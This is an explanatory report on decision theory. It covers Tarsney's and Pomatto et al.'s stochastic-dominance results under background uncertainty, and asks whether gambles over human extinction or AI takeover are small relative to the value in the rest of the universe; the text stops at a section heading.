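# Are choices about human extinction or AI takeover small gambles compared with the value in the rest of the universe?

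## The question and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of one's options are uncertain. One of its harder practical problems is how to do the most good with limited money or time. For example, a philanthropist might have to choose between a health programme that is certain to save 1,000 lives and a project that will lower the chance of human extinction this century by one in a million. If we count only the about eight billion people alive now, the second project saves 8,000 lives on a simple probability-weighted count, which is eight times as many as the first. If we also count future generations, the gap grows, perhaps enormously.

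But the project has a 999,999 in a million chance of changing nothing. Many people who accept every number above would still fund the health programme, and it isn't obvious that they would be making a mistake. In *Exceeding Expectations*, the philosopher Tarsney (2019) takes the common intuition to be that choosing such a long shot is rationally permitted but not required.

Whether it really is optional may depend on two things neither project affects: how much value exists in the rest of the universe and how unsure the philanthropist is about that amount. If she is unsure enough and cares about the total, she has to rank ordinary gambles almost exactly by the probability-weighted count, however cautious she is by temperament. The open question is whether gambles on human extinction, or on AI systems taking control of the future, are small enough to count as ordinary.

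### Expected value and two kinds of caution

The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An option with a 50% chance of saving ten lives and a 50% chance of saving none has an expected value of five lives. A person is *risk-averse about total value* if she prefers a guaranteed total to a gamble with the same expected total.

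Orthodox decision theory allows this even where lives are at stake and each life counts the same. The theory tells people to maximize expected *utility*, which need not increase in proportion to the good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, even someone who cares only about total welfare may use any increasing function of it, including one that flattens out as welfare grows. Tarsney points out that the standard axioms do not require anyone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten. They even allow someone to turn down saving 1,000 lives for certain in favour of a 1% chance of saving 1,001.

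Some philosophers have tried to close this gap by arguing that a person who always maximizes expected value is virtually certain to come out ahead over an endless series of independent gambles, but nobody faces an endless series. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, agrees that the usual arguments fail against risk-averse rival theories and offers a new one, based on what all but the most risk-averse people would want from the whole series of decisions to which a given choice belongs. This argument seems weakest for choices about extinction or AI takeover, because a decision that may settle a civilization's entire future does not fit easily into a series of similar decisions whose good and bad luck average out.

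Risk aversion is therefore not ruled out, and it can change the answer in the philanthropist's case. If she gives each further unit of value less weight the more there already is, she will count the vast future that survival might bring at less than its full size, which favours saving the 1,000 lives for sure. But risk aversion can also favour trying to prevent extinction, because cautious people insure against bad outcomes, and a universe in which humanity died out early may be one. Which effect is stronger depends on how likely survival already is and on what else the universe contains.

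All of this concerns caution about how good the world as a whole turns out to be. Many donors instead want to be confident that *their own* money did some good. Someone who dreads spending a career on a project that changes nothing, for example, is risk-averse about the difference she makes. She compares the world with her project to the world without it, so anything the project does not affect cancels out, whether that is the lives of medieval peasants or a civilization ten billion light years away. However uncertain she is about those things, it does not affect her choice. The results described here apply to people who judge an option at least partly by how much value the resulting world contains, so they do not apply to her.

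The words "at least partly" extend the argument beyond strict utilitarians. As Tarsney points out, a person may also care about keeping promises or respecting rights. The argument still applies to her as long as total value makes an additive contribution to her reasons and her other reasons are not enormous compared with her uncertainty about the total.

### Payoffs, background and dominance

Tarsney distinguishes what a choice brings about from everything else, using the example of a young person choosing a fund for her retirement savings. She cares only about her net worth at 65. The *simple payoff* of buying shares in a fund is what they will be worth by then. Her background is her other assets, whose value doesn't depend on the fund she picks. For a person who cares about the total value of the world, the simple payoff is the value her choice brings about, and *background value* is all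 the value in the world that her choice does not affect.

The argument needs two assumptions about how these are related. One is independence, meaning that knowing how much background value there is would not help her predict which option she will take or how it will turn out. This assumption is natural for a donation to a clinic. It is harder to accept for extinction, since facts about how often intelligent life arises and how long it lasts could bear on both humanity's prospects and what exists elsewhere.

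The other is additivity, meaning that the overall value of an outcome is its simple payoff plus its background value. The main requirement is that if two outcomes share the same background, the one with the better simple payoff is better overall, whatever that background is. Together with some more technical conditions, this guarantees that suitable numbers for value exist, so Tarsney doesn't have to assume them. Someone who thinks the goodness of a world is the *average* welfare of its inhabitants will reject additivity, because on that view adding one moderately happy life improves a miserable world and worsens a blissful one.

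This report mainly uses two quantities. The *stake*, V, is the difference in value between the best and the worst outcome the choice could bring about, however improbable those outcomes are. The *background spread*, ρ, measures how wide a person's uncertainty about background value is.

The last idea is stochastic dominance. Option A *stochastically dominates* option B if, for every level of value, A is at least as likely as B to reach it, and for at least one level A is more likely. Tarsney illustrates this with two tickets for a fair coin toss. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails, and each pays nothing otherwise.

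| Chance of winning at least | Heads ticket | Tails ticket |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 | 1 |
| $1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The Tails ticket dominates the Heads ticket even though it pays nothing if the coin lands heads. One way to see why this should settle the matter is to consider a third ticket that pays $2 on heads. To anyone who cares only about the money, this ticket is exactly as good as the Tails ticket, which pays $2 on tails. The third ticket is also better than the Heads ticket, because it pays more on heads and the same on tails.

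Refusing dominated options is among the least controversial principles of rational choice. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) uses an equivalent definition of dominance, under which one gamble dominates another when every increasing utility function gives it at least as high an expected utility and the two gambles have different distributions. So all expected-utility maximizers who prefer more value to less will accept a dominance verdict, whether they are reckless or extremely timid about risk.

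Theories that depart from expected utility also satisfy the principle. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, perhaps the best-known philosophical defence of risk aversion, lets a person give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. To value a gamble, she starts with its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. If one option is at least as likely as another to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some, the weighting cannot reverse their ranking. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed normative theory that violates the principle. The original version of prospect theory, a psychological account of how people actually choose, allowed violations. Largely for that reason, a revised version published by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1992 replaced it.

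By itself, though, the principle seems too weak to be very useful. In most real choices, each option offers a better chance of one thing and a worse chance of another, so neither dominates.

### The Basic Gamble

Uncertainty about the background changes that, as Tarsney's *Basic Gamble* illustrates. The gamble has a 0.5 probability of saving two lives and otherwise causes one death. The example counts only the number of lives and ignores any special objection to causing a death. The gamble's expected value is half a life, compared with zero for doing nothing, and its stake is three lives. Without background uncertainty, it does not dominate doing nothing, because it has a better chance of saving two lives but a worse chance of avoiding a loss.

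Now let the person care about the total value of the world, and let her be unsure how much of it there is already. Pick any level of total value and call it x. Compared with doing nothing, the gamble can alter whether the world reaches x in only two ways. If the background falls short of x by no more than two lives, winning lifts the total to the line or over it. If the background clears x by less than one life, losing drags the total under. Since the background is independent of the gamble, the probabilities multiply:

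- increase in the chance of reaching x = 0.5 × the probability that the background lies between x − 2 and x
- decrease in the chance of reaching x = 0.5 × the probability that it lies between x and x + 1

If the increase is larger than the decrease at every x, the gamble dominates doing nothing. The first window is two lives wide and the second only one, so the increase is twice the decrease where probability is spread evenly. The condition can fail only where probability density rises steeply from left to right, because the narrower window then covers a region of higher density. Tarsney notes that the condition holds if the density never changes by more than a factor of two over a stretch of three lives.

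He models background value with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak in the middle and falls exponentially on both sides at a rate set by ρ. He takes ρ to be about 167 lives, which makes the person 95% confident that background value lies within 500 lives of her central guess. The gamble adds about 0.164 percentage points to her chance of reaching a total 100 lives below that guess and takes away about 0.083, so overall she is more likely to reach it if she gambles. The same is true of every other total, so fear of a bad total doesn't favour doing nothing.

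Tarsney lowers the chance of saving two lives from 0.5 to p, keeps the 0.5 chance of causing a death, and has nothing happen in the remaining cases. The altered gamble has positive expected value once p exceeds 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing once p exceeds about 0.25226. A risk-averse person may therefore decline a gamble with positive expected value only if p is between those two figures. This result assumes a background uncertainty of a few hundred lives, which is far too small for the total value of the universe.

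Distant things that nobody can affect can bear on what a person ought to do, even though they don't change which outcome of the gamble is better, or by how much. They matter to a person who is cautious about total value, because the total includes the rest of the universe. She already faced a large gamble over that total, and the choice in front of her adds very little to it. A donor who is cautious about the difference she herself makes can still refuse the Basic Gamble, on the ground that it gives her an even chance of doing harm. But she then picks the option less likely to reach any given level of total value.

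None of this holds if the background is too narrow. When ρ is a single life, doing nothing has about an 82% chance of reaching the level one life below the central guess, while the gamble has about a 74% chance, so a cautious person can reasonably prefer to do nothing. With a Laplace background, the argument starts to hold when ρ is about 2.08 lives.

### The result and its condition

The general *near-expected-value result* is that when uncertainty about background value is wide enough and has *large tails*, the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominates its rival unless the two are very close in expected value. Large tails means that the probability density falls off no faster than exponentially at the extremes, which rules out a bell curve.

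Whether the background uncertainty is "wide enough" depends on what is at stake. The arithmetic of the Basic Gamble is the same whether the unit is one life or the whole future of a civilization. If the gamble adds two such futures or destroys one, the changeover comes when the background spread ρ is about 2.08 civilizational futures. If each future would hold trillions of lives, a spread of 167 lives is far too small, and so is one of 167 billion. The condition is therefore that the stake V is small compared with ρ.

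Ordinary charity plausibly meets this condition by a wide margin. An *existential-scale choice*, one that could change whether a civilization has a long future or what form that future takes, may not. The philanthropist's project has only a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference, but V ignores probabilities, so her stake is everything that would be lost if humanity died out. A choice that bears on AI takeover may have a stake of the same order, if the future under AI control would be far worse or far better than the one people would otherwise have. The theorems don't show whether uncertainty about the rest of the universe is wider than stakes this large.

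The idea dates from July 2018, when Tarsney first posted his paper and Pomatto and colleagues posted theirs. Each side describes the other's work as independent. Pomatto and colleagues, who are economists, were thinking of household finances, where people face risks to their jobs and house prices that they cannot insure against. They proved that whenever one gamble has a higher mean than another, some independent background risk makes the first dominant over the second. They also proved that no background risk with a finite mean can do this for a gamble whose mean is not higher.

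Pomatto and colleagues give the example of a gamble that pays $12 or loses $10 with equal probability. It dominates taking nothing, given a suitable background risk with a standard deviation of $3,525. That risk is 99% an ordinary bell curve, and the other 1% makes the tails heavier. Economists already knew that expected-utility maximizers with smooth utility functions are almost risk-neutral about sufficiently small gambles. Pomatto and colleagues extended the point to anyone who respects stochastic dominance. But their theorem shows only that a suitable background risk exists, and they could construct one to fit the gamble. Tarsney added the claim that people who care about the total value of the universe are in the required state of uncertainty, or ought to be.

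In the 2019 version of his paper, Tarsney proposed that avoiding dominated options is all that rationality requires. The question about existential choices rests only on the weaker and much more widely accepted claim that choosing a dominated option is irrational. His article on the subject, *Expected Value, to a Point*, is forthcoming in the philosophy journal *Noûs*, according to his University of Toronto page. In his short book *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Cambridge University Press, 2026), Tarsney argues that any view meeting a minimal standard of rationality must very often rank real options by expected value, but that people have some freedom to do otherwise in extreme enough cases.

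## What "small compared with the background" means exactly

The Basic Gamble has a stake of three lives and dominates doing nothing once the background spread reaches about 2.08 lives. So a gamble can dominate even when its stake is somewhat larger than the spread, at least if it is as favourable as this one. A gamble that is only slightly better than break-even needs a wider background spread to dominate. To make "small" exact, we need to know how far an option's expected gains must exceed its expected losses, at a given ratio of V to ρ, before everyone who respects dominance has to take it.

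### Tarsney's condition

For any pair of options, Tarsney compares their chances of reaching each possible level of simple payoff. The first option's *expected advantage* is the amount by which its chance is higher, added up over all the levels where it is higher. Its *expected disadvantage* is the amount by which its chance is lower, added up over the levels where it is lower. The advantage minus the disadvantage is exactly the first option's expected value minus the second's.

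In the Basic Gamble, gambling adds 0.5 to the probability of reaching any payoff above zero and up to two lives, compared with doing nothing. This is an advantage of 0.5 × 2 = 1. It also subtracts 0.5 from the probability of reaching any payoff above −1 and up to zero, which is a disadvantage of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The advantage minus the disadvantage is half a life, which is the gamble's expected value. The ratio of advantage to disadvantage is 2.

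In 2019 Tarsney called his result the Upper Bound Theorem, and he later renamed it the Sufficiency Theorem. The first option stochastically dominates the second whenever

expected advantage ÷ expected disadvantage > the largest ratio between the background's densities at two points no further apart than V.

Let x be any level of total value. A lead at simple payoff t helps the world reach x only if the background is x − t, so the lead counts in proportion to the background density at that point. Deficits count in the same way, and all the relevant points lie within a stretch of length V. If the density were constant over that stretch, the option with the higher expected value would have the better chance of reaching x. At worst, the density is lowest wherever the option leads and highest wherever it trails, which shrinks the advantage relative to the disadvantage by at most a factor equal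 to the largest density ratio. If the advantage was more than that many times the disadvantage before this weighting, it is still larger afterward. The same argument works for every x, so the option is ahead at every level.

Tarsney defines large tails by how fast the density changes in proportion to its own height. On a bell curve, this proportional rate grows without limit away from the centre, so the largest density ratio over any fixed distance is infinite, and no gamble with a possible loss can satisfy the condition. On a Laplace distribution, the rate is 1/ρ on both sides of the peak, so the density ratio over a distance V is never more than e^(V/ρ). Other large-tailed distributions also have a maximum rate, and the same limit holds for them if ρ is set to one divided by that rate.

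| Stake ÷ spread (V/ρ) | Largest density ratio, e^(V/ρ) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 22,026 |

When the stake is a hundredth of the spread, an option dominates as soon as its expected advantage is a little over 1% larger than its expected disadvantage, which leaves hardly any room for caution. When the stake is a tenth of the spread, the margin is about 11%. There is no cut-off at which a stake stops being small, but by the last row the theorem is almost useless, because few real options have an expected advantage 22,000 times their expected disadvantage.

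The table makes the requirement look stricter than it is, though, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the Basic Gamble, the condition guarantees dominance only when e^(3/ρ) is below 2, which requires a spread ρ above about 4.33 lives, whereas the true threshold is 2.08.

### An exact test for a Laplace background

With a Laplace background, and a gamble that we are comparing with simply leaving things as they are, we can replace the sufficient condition with an exact one. Let X be the gamble's simple payoff, with the status quo at zero, and write E[…] for a probability-weighted average. The test is that the gamble dominates the status quo if and only if

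E[e^(−X/ρ)] ≤ 1.

Let B(x) be the chance that the background is less than x, and set the central guess to zero. Then B(x) = ½e^(x/ρ) when x is negative.

Start with a level x so bad that it stays below the central guess even after we allow for the gamble's worst loss. If the gamble pays v, the total falls short of x exactly when the background falls short of x − v. The chance of that is ½e^((x − v)/ρ), which equals B(x) × e^(−v/ρ). Averaging over the gamble's possible payoffs gives

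chance of falling short of x with the gamble = B(x) × E[e^(−X/ρ)].

Without the gamble, the chance is B(x). So if the average exceeds 1, the gamble makes very bad totals more likely and cannot dominate.

We still need to show that a gamble which passes at these very bad levels passes everywhere. Write z for e^(x/ρ). Below the central guess, B is z/2, a straight line. Above it, B is 1 − 1/(2z), which flattens out as z grows. The two pieces meet at z = 1 with the same slope, so the graph of B against z never bends upwards. For such a curve, the average of its heights at several points is never more than its height at the average point. A payoff of v moves us from z to z × e^(−v/ρ), so the average new position is z × E[e^(−X/ρ)]. If the gamble passes the test, that average is no greater than z. Since B rises with z, the chance of falling short with the gamble is then no greater than B(x) at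 every level x. At high enough levels it is strictly smaller, so the gamble dominates.

The derivation also shows that the last people to accept a favourable gamble are those who care most about avoiding extremely bad totals, because a gamble first fails at those levels.

We can check the test against numbers we already have. For the Basic Gamble, the test requires 0.5e^(1/ρ) + 0.5e^(−2/ρ) to be at most 1. This holds when e^(1/ρ) is at most 1.618, which means ρ is at least 2.08 lives.

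For Tarsney's altered version, in which the chance of saving two lives is p, the test becomes

0.5e^(1/ρ) + (0.5 − p) + pe^(−2/ρ) ≤ 1,

which rearranges to

p ≥ 0.5(e^(1/ρ) − 1) ÷ (1 − e^(−2/ρ)).

With Tarsney's spread of 166.9 lives, the top of the fraction is 0.0030047 and the bottom is 0.0119114, so p must be at least 0.25226. Tarsney got the same figure by finding the upper limit of the probability that each level x requires. As the spread grows, the threshold approaches the 0.25 that expected value requires. With a spread of a million lives, it is about 0.2500004.

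The exact test is much less strict than the condition in the table above. For a gamble with even chances of a gain and a loss, where V is the gain plus the loss, the exact test requires the gain to be 1.63 times the loss if V equals ρ, whereas Tarsney's condition requires 2.72 times. If V is ten times ρ, the gain has to be about 13 times the loss instead of 22,026 times. A 13-fold requirement still allows a great deal of caution, but real choices might meet it.

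In economics, a person with *constant absolute risk aversion* has the utility function −e^(−aw), where w is how much she has in total and a measures her caution. Her attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on how well off she already is, and she accepts X exactly when E[e^(−aX)] is at most 1. When a = 1/ρ, this is the test for dominance. So with a Laplace background, everyone must accept any gamble she would accept without a background.

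She is noticeably cautious about gambles as large as ρ. She values an even chance of gaining ρ at only 0.38ρ, well below its expected value of 0.5ρ. But she values an even chance of gaining 0.01ρ at 0.00499ρ, almost exactly its expected value of 0.005ρ. Roughly, a gamble is "small" here if it is so much smaller than ρ that she values it at close to its expected value.

### Other backgrounds, and choices between two risks

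Real uncertainty about the universe won't follow a Laplace distribution exactly. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of the test for backgrounds of other shapes. It defines a background's size as one divided by the fastest rate at which its density rises, in proportion to the density's height. For a Laplace distribution, this is ρ. It measures a gamble by its *riskiness*, an index that Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano proposed in 2008. Riskiness is one divided by the level of constant absolute risk aversion at which a person would be indifferent between taking and refusing the gamble. The Basic Gamble's riskiness is therefore 2.08 lives. Any gamble with a positive expected value dominates the status quo if its riskiness is no greater than the background's size.

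Mu and colleagues also show that no better general guarantee is possible. If a background's size is below some number s, then some favourable gamble with a riskiness of s or less fails to dominate. A particular gamble may still dominate when the background's size is below the gamble's riskiness, for example if the background's density is steep only over a very short stretch. This cannot happen with a Laplace background, because its density is equally steep all the way down the left side.

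A background with heavier tails isn't automatically larger, because size depends on steepness. Tarsney reruns his altered gamble with a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. He keeps the same 95% range of 500 lives either side of the central guess, which requires the Cauchy to be much more sharply peaked than the Laplace. Its size by the measure of Mu and colleagues is 39.35 lives, compared with 166.9 for the Laplace. Putting 39.35 into the formula for p gives 0.25969, the figure Tarsney reports. The heavier tails make the dominance requirement slightly weaker.

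People with constant absolute risk aversion greater than 1/ρ pose a puzzle. Their attitude to a gamble isn't supposed to depend on what they already have, so how can uncertainty about what they already have force them to accept a gamble they would otherwise refuse? Mu and colleagues reply that such a person's expected utility is minus infinity whether she gambles or not. Her utility function no longer ranks the two options, so it gives her no reason to refuse. The claim that every expected-utility maximizer must agree with a dominance verdict covers only people whose expected utilities are finite.

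The exponential test compares a gamble with a fixed status quo, but existential choices rarely have one. Humanity may survive or die out whichever project the philanthropist funds, so she is choosing between two risky options, X and Y. With a Laplace background, X can dominate Y only if E[e^(−X/ρ)] ≤ E[e^(−Y/ρ)], which comes from comparing the options at very bad totals, and E[e^(X/ρ)] ≥ E[e^(Y/ρ)], which comes from comparing them at very good totals. Meeting both conditions may not be enough, because Y could still be more likely to reach some total in between. Mu and colleagues show that if X has the higher expected value, it dominates Y under every background that is large enough on both sides. Tarsney's condition covers any two options, so it applies here unchanged.

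### Some background, or the one we have

The theorem of Pomatto and colleagues shows only that some suitable background risk, or noise, exists for a given pair of gambles. It doesn't show that the background risk we actually face is suitable. Similarly, for any debt there is some salary large enough to repay it, but a particular debtor may not earn that much.

Their noise gets its heavy tails from a random number of shocks, usually none, whose distribution they calculate from the probabilities in the two gambles. If every payoff is a trillion times larger, the same construction, scaled up, produces noise a trillion times wider. The theorem therefore holds for gambles over the futures of whole civilizations, but it gives no reason to think that anyone's actual uncertainty is that wide.

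In an appendix, Pomatto and colleagues come closer to a usable result. Suppose two lotteries have no gains or losses larger than M, and their expected values differ by at least a fraction ε of M. Then the same noise works for every such pair, and its standard deviation never needs to exceed 30M/ε. For lotteries that pay between −$10 and $10 and differ by at least $1 in expected value, that limit is $3,000. The required noise grows as the range of payoffs widens or the gap in expected value narrows.

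Pomatto and colleagues also note that if adding a noise makes one gamble dominate another, it still does after any further independent noise is added. So a person applying the argument to the universe doesn't have to know the whole shape of her uncertainty. Suppose that her uncertainty about life in very distant galaxies is wide enough for the gamble in front of her, and is independent both of that gamble and of everything else she is unsure about. Then the rest of her uncertainty, whatever its shape, cannot undo the dominance.

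Mu and colleagues contrast their theorem with the earlier one, whose noise was "tailored" to the two gambles. Theirs starts from the size of the background and covers every background at least that large, so one can check it against the risks people face. Take a gamble with even chances of winning $11 and losing $10. Its riskiness is about $110, and accepting it dominates refusing if the person's other wealth follows a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of at least $156. An investor with $100,000 in an S&P 500 index fund ought to accept, because her wealth already has a standard deviation of about $1,000 by the end of the day and $15,000 by the end of the year.

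Mu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Nicholas Barberis, Ming Huang and Richard Thaler, in which 71% of a group of clients of an American bank turned down a hypothetical even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. The clients' median wealth was over $10 million, and background risk with a standard deviation of $7,785 would have been enough to make taking the gamble dominate turning it down. Mu and colleagues conclude that, unless people who refuse such a gamble are willing to choose dominated options, they must be judging it by itself and ignoring the other risks they face, which economists call *narrow framing*.

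Mu and colleagues say that their results on small gambles do not bear on how people treat large ones. This is because riskiness scales with payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by 10,000 also multiplies the riskiness by 10,000. An even chance of winning $110,000 or losing $100,000 becomes dominant only when the background risk has a standard deviation of about $1.56 million. The investor's background risk has a standard deviation of only $15,000, so she can refuse the gamble without violating dominance.

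Her position is a reasonable model for existential choices. A household's background uncertainty dwarfs a $10 bet but may not dwarf a bet on the house.

### A long shot is as large as its prize

Most projects a donor could fund would change the chance of extinction by far less than one in a million, and their expected gain may be modest. Neither fact makes these gambles small compared with the background.

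To see this, compare a long shot, with a probability p of gaining V, with a sure gain of c. Taking the sure gain just shifts the total up by c, so the long shot dominates it exactly when the long shot *minus c* passes the exponential test. If p is small and c is tiny compared with ρ, the test reduces, to a very close approximation, to

pV ÷ c ≥ (V/ρ) ÷ (1 − e^(−V/ρ)).

The left side is the long shot's expected gain as a multiple of the sure gain. The right side is the multiple it has to reach, and p doesn't appear there. The required multiple is 1.005 when V is a hundredth of ρ, 1.05 when V is a tenth of ρ, 1.58 when the two are equal, and 10 when V is ten times ρ.

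Suppose the background spread is a trillion lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten billion lives has an expected gain of ten lives, and it dominates saving 9.95 lives for certain. Caution is almost irrelevant even at such long odds, because the prize is only a hundredth of the spread. If the prize rises to ten trillion lives and the probability stays the same, the expected gain rises to 10,000 lives. That is still only a hundred-millionth of the spread, but the long shot now dominates sure gains only up to about 1,000 lives. Someone who prefers to save 2,000 people for certain gives up four-fifths of the expected value, but she isn't choosing a dominated option.

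The riskiness index behaves the same way. If a long shot has twice the expected gain of the sure option, its riskiness is about 0.63V, whether the chance of success is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

The reason is that a gain of v multiplies the chance of a total below some dire level by e^(−v/ρ). A gain of ρ removes just under two-thirds of that chance, and a gain of 10ρ removes practically all of it. A gain of 20ρ removes almost nothing more, although it counts for twice as much in expected value. Making the gain less likely scales down the benefit, but the benefit still isn't proportional to the size of the gain.

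The effect is far stronger with losses, because e^(V/ρ) has no upper limit. Suppose the spread is still a trillion lives, and a donation saves 1,000 lives for certain but has a tiny chance of losing ten trillion. The donation dominates doing nothing only if that chance is below about one in 22 trillion. At that probability, the expected loss is less than half a life, compared with 1,000 lives saved. V has to ignore probabilities because an outcome that barely changes the expected value can still decide whether one option dominates another.

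### The other reason for being nearly risk-neutral

A stake that is small compared with the background spread gives one reason to rank options almost by expected value. Many people have another reason, which doesn't depend on the rest of the universe. An expected-utility maximizer is cautious because her utility function bends. Her *bending range* is the distance over which it bends appreciably, which is 1/a for someone with constant absolute risk aversion a. Over much shorter distances the function is nearly a straight line, so she ranks options almost by expected value.

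Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt worked this out for gambles with money. As Pomatto and colleagues describe their result, a gamble's expected value shrinks in proportion to its size, but the deduction for risk shrinks with the square of its size, so a gamble a tenth as large has a hundredth of the deduction.

The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that an expected-utility maximizer who refuses favorable small gambles across a wide range of wealth must also refuse extremely favorable large ones. In an example that Mu and colleagues repeat, a risk-averse expected-utility maximizer refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth below $300,000. At any wealth below $290,000, she must then also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million. Her caution about $100 implies that the value of an extra dollar to her falls so fast that, a few thousand dollars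 further up, more money adds almost nothing to her utility. People who would accept the $12 million gamble should, if they maximize expected utility, be nearly risk-neutral about the $100 one, with or without background uncertainty.

The same could be true of a donor. If her utility function over the total value of the world curves noticeably only over quadrillions of lives, then saving a few thousand people is a small change on that scale. She will therefore rank charities almost as she would by expected value, even if she knows exactly how much value the rest of the universe holds.

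But a bending range constrains only the choices of someone who has it. The standard axioms allow a bending range of only a hundred lives, or a utility function with a sharp kink at some particular total. Outside expected utility theory, a person may have no bending range at all. On Buchak's risk-weighted theory, for example, the extra weight on the worse outcomes remains however small the gamble becomes. The background spread constrains the choices of people with any of these preferences, provided they respect dominance.

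For expected-utility maximizers, the two reasons combine as follows. When the background is uncertain, the choice depends on the utility of each simple payoff *averaged over all possible backgrounds*, and the averaging smooths the bends in the original utility function. For example, if someone cares only whether total value reaches a certain threshold, her utility function is a single step, which is very far from a straight line. But she doesn't know how close the background already is to the threshold, so she values each extra life by how much it raises the chance of reaching it. Over distances much shorter than ρ, that chance rises almost in a straight line.

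With a Laplace background, this holds quite generally. Adding one unit to the simple payoff shifts the background distribution by one unit, which changes the weight on each part of the utility function by a proportion of roughly 1/ρ at most. The averaged function's absolute risk aversion therefore can't exceed 1/ρ, however sharply the original function bends. It also can't exceed the original function's maximum absolute risk aversion. So, as long as a person's expected utilities are finite, her effective bending range is at least as long as the larger of ρ and her own bending range.

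A person can be almost risk-neutral about a choice even when the condition fails. Suppose V is 100 trillion lives and ρ is one trillion, so the stake is a hundred times the spread. A person whose utility function bends only over 100 quadrillion lives is still almost exactly risk-neutral about the choice, because the stake is a thousandth of her bending range. Another person, whose function bends over ten trillion, can be very cautious about the same choice, and her uncertainty about the rest of the universe gives her no reason to change her mind. We can use evidence about what exists elsewhere to compare V with ρ, but how V compares with a person's bending range depends on her own attitude to risk. The dominance argument was attractive because it didn't depend on that attitude.

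## What follows when the stake is larger than the spread

When the stake is many times the background spread, a cautious person can depart from expected value without choosing a dominated option. But there is a limit to how far she can depart, and it depends on what she would give up by gambling, which can be tiny compared with the spread even when the prize is enormous.

### The probability a long shot needs

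With a Laplace background, a long shot with a probability p of gaining V dominates a certain good of size c exactly when the long shot minus c passes the exponential test. Written out in full, the test is

e^(c/ρ) × (1 − p + pe^(−V/ρ)) ≤ 1.

Solving for p gives

p ≥ (1 − e^(−c/ρ)) ÷ (1 − e^(−V/ρ)).

If c and V are both small compared with ρ, the right side is about c/V, the probability at which the two options have equal expected value. If V is much larger than ρ but c is still small, the denominator is close to 1 and the right side is about c/ρ, so the size of the prize no longer matters.

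The table shows the change from one regime to the other when c is much smaller than ρ.

| Stake ÷ spread (V/ρ) | Required p, as a multiple of c/V | Required p, as a multiple of c/ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 100.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00005 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The formula can also be read as requiring p × ρ(1 − e^(−V/ρ)) to be at least c. This is the ordinary expected-value rule, except that the prize counts as ρ(1 − e^(−V/ρ)) instead of V, and so never counts for more than ρ. Tarsney works out an extreme case, a 1% chance of an infinite good when ρ is 1,000. This gamble dominates a sure good only if the sure good's size is at most slightly above 10, about 1% of the spread.

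Tarsney's story of Methuselah illustrates the two regimes. Methuselah is the only sentient being who will ever exist, and he makes only one choice, between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500. The gamble is worth 150 years in expectation, but he seems free to refuse it. Then Tarsney gives him a box that will add or subtract a random number of years, drawn from a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 10,000. Now the gamble gives him a better chance of getting at least any given number of years, and refusing it looks like a mistake.

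Whether Methuselah can refuse the gamble depends on the size of the box's effect. If the distribution were Laplace, the gamble would dominate once ρ reached about 1,580 years, slightly more than the 1,500-year prize. With a ρ of 100 years, he could refuse any gamble that gave him less than a 63% chance of the prize.

Tarsney also makes the prize in his altered Basic Gamble a thousand times larger, so that the gamble has a probability p of saving 2,000 lives and still has a 0.5 probability of causing one death. The spread is about 167 lives. The gamble has positive expected value once p exceeds 0.00025, but it dominates doing nothing only once p exceeds about 0.0030. This threshold is 12 times as high because the prize is 12 times the spread. If the prize grew to two million lives, the expected-value threshold would fall by a factor of a thousand, but the dominance threshold would not change.

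The cap on the prize does not depend on the Laplace distribution's fairly thin tails. With a Cauchy background that has the same 95% range, Tarsney's threshold is about 0.0095, which permits even more caution.

### A floor under the probability

Tarsney proved a necessary condition for dominance that holds for backgrounds of every shape. He called it the Lower Bound Theorem in 2019 and later the Necessity Theorem. It again compares two options' chances of reaching each level of simple payoff. One option dominates another only if

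its largest lead at any payoff level > its largest average deficit.

To calculate the average deficit for a given total x, we find the payoff needed to reach x under each possible background. If the first option is less likely than its rival to provide that payoff, we count the difference in probability; otherwise we count zero. Then we average these values over the backgrounds. The theorem uses the x for which this average is largest.

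Against a certain good of c, the long shot leads by p at every payoff above c and up to V. It trails by 1 − p at every payoff above zero and up to c. So it can dominate only if

p > (1 − p) × the highest probability that the background gives to any interval of length c.

This condition doesn't depend on V either. However large the prize is, the long shot has at most a probability p of raising the world's total value above a given threshold. The certain good does so whenever the background value falls short of the threshold by c or less. If there is any threshold that the certain good is more likely than the long shot to get the world over, the long shot doesn't dominate.

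With a Laplace background and a small c, the highest probability of any such interval is about c/(2ρ), so the theorem's floor is about half the exact threshold of c/ρ. That is close enough to be useful when nobody knows the background's exact shape.

We can therefore always turn a dominant gamble with a possible loss into an optional one without changing its expected value. We multiply the prize and divide its probability by the same number, making that number large enough for the probability to drop below the floor. This resembles the view, defended by some philosophers, that people may ignore sufficiently small probabilities, except that the floor is not fixed. It rises with the size of the certain good and falls as the background spread grows. Tarsney adds that the floor applies to the combined probability of a set of outcomes, so describing a prize as many slightly different prizes doesn't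 push it below the floor.

### A prize of 10^52 lives

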